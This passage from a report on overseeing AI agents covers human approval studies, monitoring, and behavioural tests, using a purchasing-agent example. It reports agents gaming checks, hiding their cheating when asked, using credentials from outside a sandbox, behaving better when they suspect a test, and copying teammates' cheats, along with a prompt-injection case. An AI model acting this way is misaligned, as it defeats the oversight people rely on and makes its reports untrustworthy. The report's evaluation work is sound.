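2. A low score pulls down the scores that depend on it. Suppose an agent has 0.9 for conduct but 0.2 for accuracy, and the strength of the link is 0.8. Its usable conduct score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), or 0.32.
3. The software combines the five results in an average that stays close to the lowest.
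4. The agent keeps a permission only while the combined score, and any individual score that matters for that permission, stay above set thresholds.

The purchasing agent might need a combined score of 0.3 to read a catalogue and 0.7 to pay a supplier. If its claims about prices became unreliable, it would no longer be allowed to pay suppliers, even if it stayed polite and followed instructions.

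The researchers simulated a single agent whose chance of passing an accuracy check falls from about 90% to 30% at step 80, while its conduct stays good. The software revoked a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps later, over 400 runs. A rule based on conduct alone never revoked the permission, which was inevitable because the simulated conduct never got worse.

The experiment used no language model, and the speed of revocation is less impressive than it looks. Under the paper's formula, a healthy agent's accuracy score settles at about 0.75, and three steps after the failure it would typically have dropped only to about 0.68. The combined score must already have been close to the threshold of 0.55 to fall below it so quickly. Healthy agents would then sometimes lose permissions by chance, and Nipu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. If all five scores have equal weight,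 their proof guarantees revocation only once the accuracy score is below about 0.42, which would take roughly 22 steps.

The guarantee also depends on the company having a working test of accuracy. Arithmetic can be simple to check, but it may take weeks to learn whether a supplier's promised delivery date was true. An attacker who behaves agreeably and also passes the accuracy checks keeps the permission.

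This control also addresses a different problem from the original one. Xu and colleagues found that well-meaning agents overshared with partners they had been told to trust, while this control looks for an agent that has become unreliable. A shipping agent needs only the delivery address and the size of the boxes. The purchasing agent's software should withhold everything else, including a supplier's confidential quotes, even if the shipping agent has excellent scores on all five measures.

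## Experiments on people who supervise agents

A company that grants an agent autonomy in stages relies on the person who approves its early work to notice anything the agent does wrong. Since 2025, several groups have tested how well people do this, usually by planting errors or unwanted actions in an agent's ordinary work.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.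 Approval did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow from these:

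| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and people would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to spot too.

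Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop could be due to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many of them. It could also be due to differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous prompt and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Fatigue can't explain why people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

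Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment to justify a new default setting. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a developer whose database was at risk might have read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know someone is evaluating them usually take more care.

The experiment also didn't measure how often either side blocked harmless commands, which matters because blocking everything would produce a high block rate. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap by reporting that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

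The biggest limitation is that the commands were clearly dangerous. In the earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. An independent evaluation from April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses when the user's authorisation was ambiguous.

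Most of the purchasing agent's mistakes would be ambiguous in this way. An order for 4,000 brake cables isn't inherently dangerous, and a classifier can't identify it as excessive without data on how many bicycles the company plans to build. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with its results, since examining one important change is different from answering a fifty-first prompt, but the experiment didn't test that kind of review.

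### What the reviewer sees

People may approve bad actions because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless on its own.

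They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different display. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
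| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last display added a sentence explaining what the action would do, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. After statistical adjustment, this display reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved seven of 30 requests with either display.

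Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers stopped 45% of the forbidden requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they had only 12 requests to judge, half of them were forbidden, and judging them was the whole task. A real manager is more like Anthropic's testers, who met one forbidden request among many good ones while trying to do something else. People would therefore probably catch a smaller share of forbidden requests in everyday work than the table shows.

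Each decision took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest display than with the shortest. That adds 14 minutes a week for a manager with 50 weekly orders, which is well worth the time. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day would spend a total of nearly two hours a day on them with the fullest display.

Attackers can also target the summary itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Hossain and colleagues build their summary from recorded events and never from the agent's own account, which makes it harder for an attacker to show reviewers a misleading summary.

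### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that safety is highest when agents ask reviewers about some risky actions but not all, because each request uses up some of the reviewers' attention. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has similarly proposed sending people only the high-impact or uncertain cases.

An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gives reason for caution. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

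- People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.
- In the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People blocked 53.9% of these.
- People in the third group wrote rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked 39.6%.

After adjustment, the group with rules blocked 20.1 points less than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules did little because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had explicitly approved 133. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

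The second group's result matters more for designing approval prompts. The model had flagged every unrequested action, and seven of the ten prompts people saw were for such actions, yet people approved 46% of those actions. Good screening therefore achieves little if the person making the final decision is inclined to approve. Anthropic's classifier did well partly because it blocks actions itself.

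Some of these approvals were reasonable, however. For example, most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested step that few people would mind. The money and messages were also imaginary, so participants had little reason to protect them.

Yan suggests that software could notice when someone keeps approving the same kind of action and offer to turn the habit into a narrow rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the purchasing manager has approved 30 orders in a row from one supplier, the company should check a few of them properly before letting the agent order from that supplier without approval.

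Choosing when to ask can also reduce how often an agent asks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) place checkpoints by weighing the chance of an error at each step against the time a person needs to check the work, find the error and have the agent redo what followed. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error only 35% of the time, so a single check at the end often means redoing a lot of work.

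In one experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds when people checked the agent's work at the chosen checkpoints, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds when they checked only at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early, but late errors took 4.5% longer to deal with when people used the checkpoints. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

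The experiment measured time and preference, not how much harm people failed to prevent. The method also counts time as the only loss. For the purchasing agent, the most important checkpoint is just before it pays a supplier, because the company may be unable to recover the money.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

Many agents show a plan before they start. Reviewing one plan takes less attention than answering 50 prompts, and people seem to take the plan more seriously. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, though these rates don't show whether users reject the right plans.

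*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a trip. Three tasks came with a good plan and three with a flawed one. Some participants could edit the plan, some could step in while the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

In every group, people judged correctly whether to trust a plan about half the time, because they trusted nearly every plan. Among people who could do neither, 81% to 94% judged each good plan correctly, but only 10% to 21% judged each flawed plan correctly. Being able to edit the plans didn't improve people's judgment, and it slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale, because some people made good plans worse.

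Editing did help with one plan, which put two transactions in a single step, so the agent always missed one of them. Nobody succeeded at that task without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% of those who edited it did. Stepping in while the agent worked also helped when it tended to book the wrong itinerary, raising success from 6% or less to over 20%. Plan review therefore seems useful when the plan has a visible flaw, but many of the agent's mistakes happened later. About a third of tasks failed even when the final plan was good.

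A better interface may make plan review easier without making it more thorough. In *Waypoint* (2026), 16 people reviewed coding agents' plans in two interfaces. All but one found it easier to give feedback in the new interface, but the participants asked for 21 revisions in each and reviewed only parts of the plans in both.

People have a similar problem when they check finished work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged an agent's answers using this display and using an ordinary step-by-step record. The researchers measured the differences with Hedges' g, which expresses them in standard deviations (roughly, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large).

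| Measure | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. Misplaced confidence rose much more, but the true size of that rise is very uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. In the team's earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A purchasing agent could give the same impression by comparing five suppliers, even if it then misread the price of the cheapest.

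People are much better at catching an agent's mistakes when something visibly breaks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Like a failed test, a late delivery would alert the purchasing manager, but an order at 20% above the market price would not.

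Watching an agent work can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight online tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### How people learn when to rely on AI

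Concern about automation bias predates AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation". Automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine but deprives them of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Reliable machines make this worse, because people stop looking for failures they rarely see.

People can learn how far to rely on a machine if they get the right feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI was right about which colour of dot was most common. The AI stated its confidence each time. The colours were in fact equally common, so people could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten of 50 rounds to 87% in the last ten. When high confidence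 meant that the AI was probably wrong, average accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment found out after every round whether they had been right. The purchasing manager may wait ten weeks to learn whether a frame order was correct, and may never learn that a rejected supplier would have been cheaper. The experiment shows that people can calibrate their trust, but ordinary supervision may not provide the feedback they need to do so.

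Without that feedback, an AI's displayed confidence can mislead people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 208 people made decisions with advice from an AI. They were more confident when the AI displayed high certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale (partial eta squared 0.12, a medium effect). Whether the advice was correct affected their confidence much less (0.03). Adding explanations changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

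Other results conflict with this. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, and the quality of its explanation mattered more. However, one study measured how confident people felt in a decision and the other measured whether they changed it. Asking an AI to sound less certain isn't a reliable remedy either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites earlier work in which hedged wording made people trust all answers a little less, so they accepted fewer of them but were no more accurate.

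### Trust after a failure

People can also react too strongly to a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen a forecasting algorithm make errors became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. A manager who goes back to ordering by hand after an agent places one bad order may therefore end up with more bad orders. If the manager's trust is calibrated, the response depends on whether the error reveals a higher failure rate than the manager had assumed.

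Most experiments on repairing trust use robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises earlier work in which specific explanations restored more trust than generic ones, and explanations worked better with an apology. People also trusted a robot more when it tried to fix its mistake, even if the fix was imperfect. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes the evidence on apologies, denials, promises and explanations as mixed. In one experiment it cites, none of the four restored trust to its original level, but the robot kept making mistakes, which may have left no time for trust to recover.

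According to research cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises repair trust less effectively as failures accumulate, and breaking a promise reduces trust more than failing after a simpler repair. Evidence on language models is more limited. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but every participant received some kind of apology, so the study can't show whether apologising was better than just correcting the mistake.

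These experiments measure whether trust returns, but they don't test whether it is warranted. A language model can apologize convincingly for an error and then repeat it, so a manager's renewed trust is no substitute for proof that someone has fixed the cause.

### What this means for promoting an agent

These catch rates show that the Cloud Security Alliance's 95% acceptance threshold could be unreliable. If approvers caught only 13.6% of bad recommendations and rejected nothing else, an agent that was wrong 36% of the time would pass. With Hossain and colleagues' best display, people caught 76% of forbidden requests but also rejected 14% of legitimate ones, so even an agent that made only legitimate requests would fail. Neither figure predicts how a purchasing manager would perform.

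Automated screening has the strongest experimental support, at least when the actions are clearly dangerous and the software can block them without asking anyone. More informative prompts have some support, mainly from one small experiment. Well-timed checkpoints save time, but there is no good evidence yet that people catch more problems when they see fewer prompts. People who review plans can correct visible flaws, but they tend to trust plausible plans whether or not the plans are good.

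There is still little evidence that other common forms of oversight work. None of these experiments tested whether a manager notified after each order would cancel the bad ones in time, or whether a fortnightly review would reveal a slow drift toward one supplier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to actions it takes by itself.

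The sessions were also short, lasting about 11 minutes in Yan's experiment, 20 in Hossain and colleagues' and an hour in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues', whereas staged autonomy assumes that people form sound judgements over months. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question whether users' trust comes to match an agent's real reliability as users gain experience. Pochampally and colleagues cite research suggesting that early experiences have a lasting influence on what people delegate, because people revise their expectations slowly. If so, a manager who starts with eight weeks of easy brake-cable orders may then trust the agent too much with frame contracts.

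The manufacturer could find out by running its check with planted wrong orders in the first month and again in the sixth. If the manager catches far fewer the second time, the later approvals are weaker evidence than the early ones, even though there are more of them.

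## Safety and reliability tests as grounds for trust

A manager who misses most of an agent's mistakes needs evidence that doesn't depend on catching them. Some of this evidence can come from *behavioural indicators*, which are observable features of an agent's conduct that people treat as signs of trustworthiness. Before a company uses the agent, a tester can set up a situation where they already know what a good agent would do. Once the agent is in use, the company looks for the same features in logs and deliveries, usually without knowing what the agent should have done.

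| Indicator | Test before use | Sign to watch in use | What it tells the purchasing agent's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Past orders with known correct answers | Wrong, late or returned goods | How often the agent buys the right thing |
| Consistency | The same order several times, in varied wording | Different decisions on nearly identical orders | How much one good result is worth |
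| Staying within scope | A password within reach that the job doesn't need | Refused requests, visits to unrelated systems | How tight the technical limits must be |
| Honest reporting | An order that no supplier can fill | Gaps between the agent's reports and suppliers' records | Whether the weekly list is reliable |
| Cheating | A shortcut that meets the target but defeats its purpose | Good figures alongside poor results | Whether the agent's targets still measure its work |
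| Normal activity | A recording period under supervision | Unusual suppliers, amounts, hours or tools | That something has changed, but not whether it is wrong |

### Success and consistency

Task success looks like the simplest indicator. The manufacturer could give the agent 100 of last year's orders and count how many it gets right, but the count means little if the agent got the answers without doing the work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited the record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answer from the test's files.

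NIST calls it *solution contamination* when an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. If last year's finished orders were still in a shared folder, the purchasing agent could copy them and score 100 out of 100 without comparing any prices.

A high success rate can also hide inconsistency. If an agent gets each order right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it has an 89% chance of getting four in a row right and only a 22% chance of handling a week's 50 orders without a mistake.

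*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. All five succeeded on every group when allowed four tries, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't do so reliably. The least consistent model succeeded on nearly every group when allowed four tries, but was consistently right on only 18.6%.

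Whether mistakes are random affects what the owner can do about them. Suppose two agents each get 5% of orders wrong. The first makes random slips, so running each order three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate to about 0.7%. The second always misreads one supplier's delivery terms, so repetition doesn't help. A test that runs each order once can't distinguish the two agents.

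Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong, so their percentages do not estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. They also used single questions without tools, and an agent that takes many steps to place an order has more chances to go wrong. Their most useful result for the manufacturer may be that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. An agent that handles suppliers' emails well could still misread a scanned size chart, so the company should test email handling and chart reading separately.

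### Staying within scope

Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox to test whether they would stay within their permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

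These rates describe what the models did when they had an opportunity, and the owner partly controls how many opportunities there are. If the purchasing agent came across someone else's working password in one order out of 100, it would misuse a password about 39 times in 10,000 orders at Mythos 5's rate and about three times at Mythos 5.2's. If the company removed nine in ten of the stray passwords, an agent with Mythos 5's rate would misuse one about four times in the same number of orders, so removing them would reduce misuse nearly as much as changing the model. The test scenarios weren't about buying bicycle parts, so the real rates could be quite different.

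Once an agent is in use, the easiest warning signs to collect are its requests that other systems refuse. When a supplier's system refuses a $6,000 order, it prevents the loss and records that the agent tried. One refused request may come from a misunderstanding, but repeated attempts to reach the payroll system would be hard to explain that way.

### Cheating

In *reward hacking*, an agent satisfies a task's checks while violating the task's intent. If the manager judges the purchasing agent by its share of on-time deliveries, the agent could cheat by changing the required dates in the company's planning system.

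The security company Gray Swan publishes the results of its safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

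| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The sample is small, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the models near the top is uncertain. However, the gap between them and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. The ranking also depends on the indicator. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, although they cheated more often than OpenAI's. For a purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails, resistance to hidden instructions may matter more than a low rate of cheating.

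Cheating is hard to detect. NIST had people confirm each case its review software found, but warned that the software could have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or AI graders by planting shortcuts whose use software can reliably detect. The manufacturer could similarly leave a file of competitors' bids in the test folder, tell the agent not to open it, and log whether it does.

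This method misses shortcuts that nobody thought to plant. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative forum post based on a couple of days' work, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark of such traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable hardly cheated on most of the traps, but when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in the scoring, it exploited them.

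Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for both models. The two results could both be right, because a cheating rate depends on the scenarios tested. The manufacturer can use published rates to decide which models to try, but it needs scenarios from its own purchasing to estimate how often an agent would cheat there.

### Honest reporting of failure

An agent that fails on 4% of orders and reports half of its failures produces a weekly list of failures about as long as one that fails on 2% and reports them all. The second agent is much more useful, because the manager can fix every problem.

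The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The tasks had clear rules and an intended route to a hidden string of text, so AISI could compare what a model did with what it was allowed to do. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

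False reports can mislead researchers too. When software flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first suspected a fault in the software, because the model's account of its work was convincing. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed from those in its account in a way that mattered.

The manufacturer can test the agent's honesty by asking it to order from a supplier with which the manufacturer has closed its account. An honest agent reports that the order failed, rather than claiming success or quietly buying from another supplier. Once the agent is in use, the manufacturer should compare its reports with suppliers' confirmations, which the agent didn't write.

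### Departure from a normal pattern

The remaining indicator, deviation from a *baseline*, can be measured without knowing the right answer. To build the baseline, the company records several weeks of ordinary work and summarises it in measures such as orders per day, value per order, suppliers contacted, tools used and hours of activity. Software then calculates how far each new day is from the average in standard deviations, a measure of normal variation. If the agent averages ten orders a day with a standard deviation of three, a day with 25 orders is five standard deviations above average, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would alert the manager.

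Some alarms happen by chance. If a measure follows a bell curve, it will fall more than three standard deviations from its average on about 0.27% of ordinary days. With 20 unrelated measures, at least one will do so on about 5% of ordinary days, or roughly once a month for an agent that works on weekdays.

Legitimate new work is harder for monitoring software to handle. Suppose a manufacturer decides to build an electric bicycle. Its agent writes to 12 battery makers that it has never dealt with, works at night to reach suppliers in Taiwan, and opens safety certificates for the first time. All of this is far outside the agent's baseline, and a hijacked agent might set off the same alarms. The software measures how unusual the activity is, and here a manager asked for unusual work. If the company starts ten such projects for every hijacking, and each project and hijacking triggers one alarm,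 ten out of 11 alarms will be false.

It's better to register the new task first, with the suppliers, tools and amounts it should involve, than to switch off the alarms during the launch. The software can then accept emails to battery makers but still alert the manager if the agent changes a brake supplier's bank details. Switching off the alarms would leave the company exposed while the agent is dealing with strangers.

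A baseline also treats whatever happened during the recording period as normal, including mistakes. If the software updates the baseline every week, a slow drift toward one supplier will come to count as normal too. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring should detect. A baseline may help with the last two, but it can miss mistakes, because an order for the wrong size of frame can look ordinary.

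### When a model suspects a test

Tests before deployment are good grounds for trusting an agent only if it behaves the same way in use, and a model that suspects it is being tested might behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

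A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if the model also infers what the testers want and changes its behaviour to match. The 96% figure also doesn't measure how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it does so nearly as often there, its behaviour in tests may be fairly representative.

Comparing runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is no longer much help, since only about four in 100 runs would be free of such suspicion. Researchers learn more by changing what they tell the model. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) did this at OpenAI for *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, using long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's real purpose substantially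 improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

In a comparison of the tests with similar situations in real use, all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the tests' purpose wrongly. Test awareness can therefore make an agent look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

In peralice's tests of a single scenario with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. A company that saw only the 7% would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating in that scenario by a factor of nearly five.

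The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the added line both reveals that there is a test and hints at what it measures. Still, they suggest that newer models may react more strongly to such hints. After an incident during one of AISI's tests, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

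One response is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among its methods, alongside fixed tests and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The manufacturer can go further at little cost. It could give the agent each day's real emails and stock figures for a fortnight, while a gateway holds every order and the manager buys as usual. Because the material is real, the agent would have few clues that it was being tested. The trial would show which orders the agent would place, but not how it would handle a late delivery or a dispute.

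Monitoring an agent during its actual work avoids the problem of whether test results carry over to that work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of checks on the company's internal agents. Probes first read signals inside the model, another model then acts as a reviewer, and in further layers agents investigate before people respond. But monitoring may catch a problem only after some harm, and it often relies on the reasoning a model writes down as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's full report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

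Developers also choose and report most of their own tests, a weakness that outside evaluators address. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week arrangement in which the research organisation's staff work inside OpenAI and review how well its tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, although Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to developers. Independence makes a result more credible, but a model can pick up signs that it is being tested just as easily in an outsider's test as in its developer's.

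### How far a result survives a change

A test result describes one combination of model, tools, instructions and task. Changing the model can change the result a great deal. Gray Swan's cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, and Anthropic's sandbox rate fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. A company that had tested only the older model could not have known that the newer one would do better. A shared brand name is also weak evidence of how a model will behave, since cheating rates among Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

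Instructions can matter as much as the model. When Kouremetis added a strict warning that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but cheating increased in four of the 22 models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test. A warning that makes one purchasing agent more careful could therefore make its replacement cheat more, so the company should retest the wording whenever it changes the model.

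A new tool can give an agent opportunities to misbehave that earlier tests didn't cover. An agent that has never had web access could not have looked up a solution online, so its clean record is no evidence of what it would do with a browser.

An agent's behavior also depends on the agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem where they could see no teammates' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A company that tests its purchasing agent alone therefore learns little about how the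 agent will behave when it shares a workspace with shipping and warranty agents.

The manufacturer can estimate how much of its old evidence still applies. Let c be the share of orders that a change affects:

```
new limit on failure rate = (1 − c) × limit for unaffected orders
                            + c × limit for affected orders
```

Suppose the agent gets a tool for reading technical drawings, which it will use in 20% of orders. It has already handled 300 varied test orders that don't need the tool without a mistake, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on their failure rate is about 1%. Nobody has tested the new tool, so the limit for orders that use it is 100%, and the overall limit is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. After 60 clean tests with drawings, the limit for orders that use the tool falls to 5% and the overall limit to 1.8%. Because the calculation combines two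 95% limits, the company can be only about 90% confident in the result.

This works only if the tool doesn't affect the other orders. A new model affects every order, so c is 1 and none of the old limit carries over. When the company compares the two versions on its old test orders, it should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on six of 300 orders, eight differences between the old and new versions are only weak evidence of change, although someone should still check whether any of the eight would be costly.

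| Change | Evidence most in doubt | Reasonable reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | All of it, including the activity baseline | Full tests before the switch, then closer review for some weeks |
| The agent gets a tool or wider access | Scope and cheating | Tests in which the agent can misuse the new access |
| The manager changes instructions or targets | Cheating and honest reporting | Shortcuts that fit the new target, plus a sample of ordinary orders |
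| The agent takes on a new kind of task | Task success and consistency | Repeated trials of that task, with a person approving the first real ones |
| Other agents join the work | Results from testing the agent alone | Tests with the whole group |

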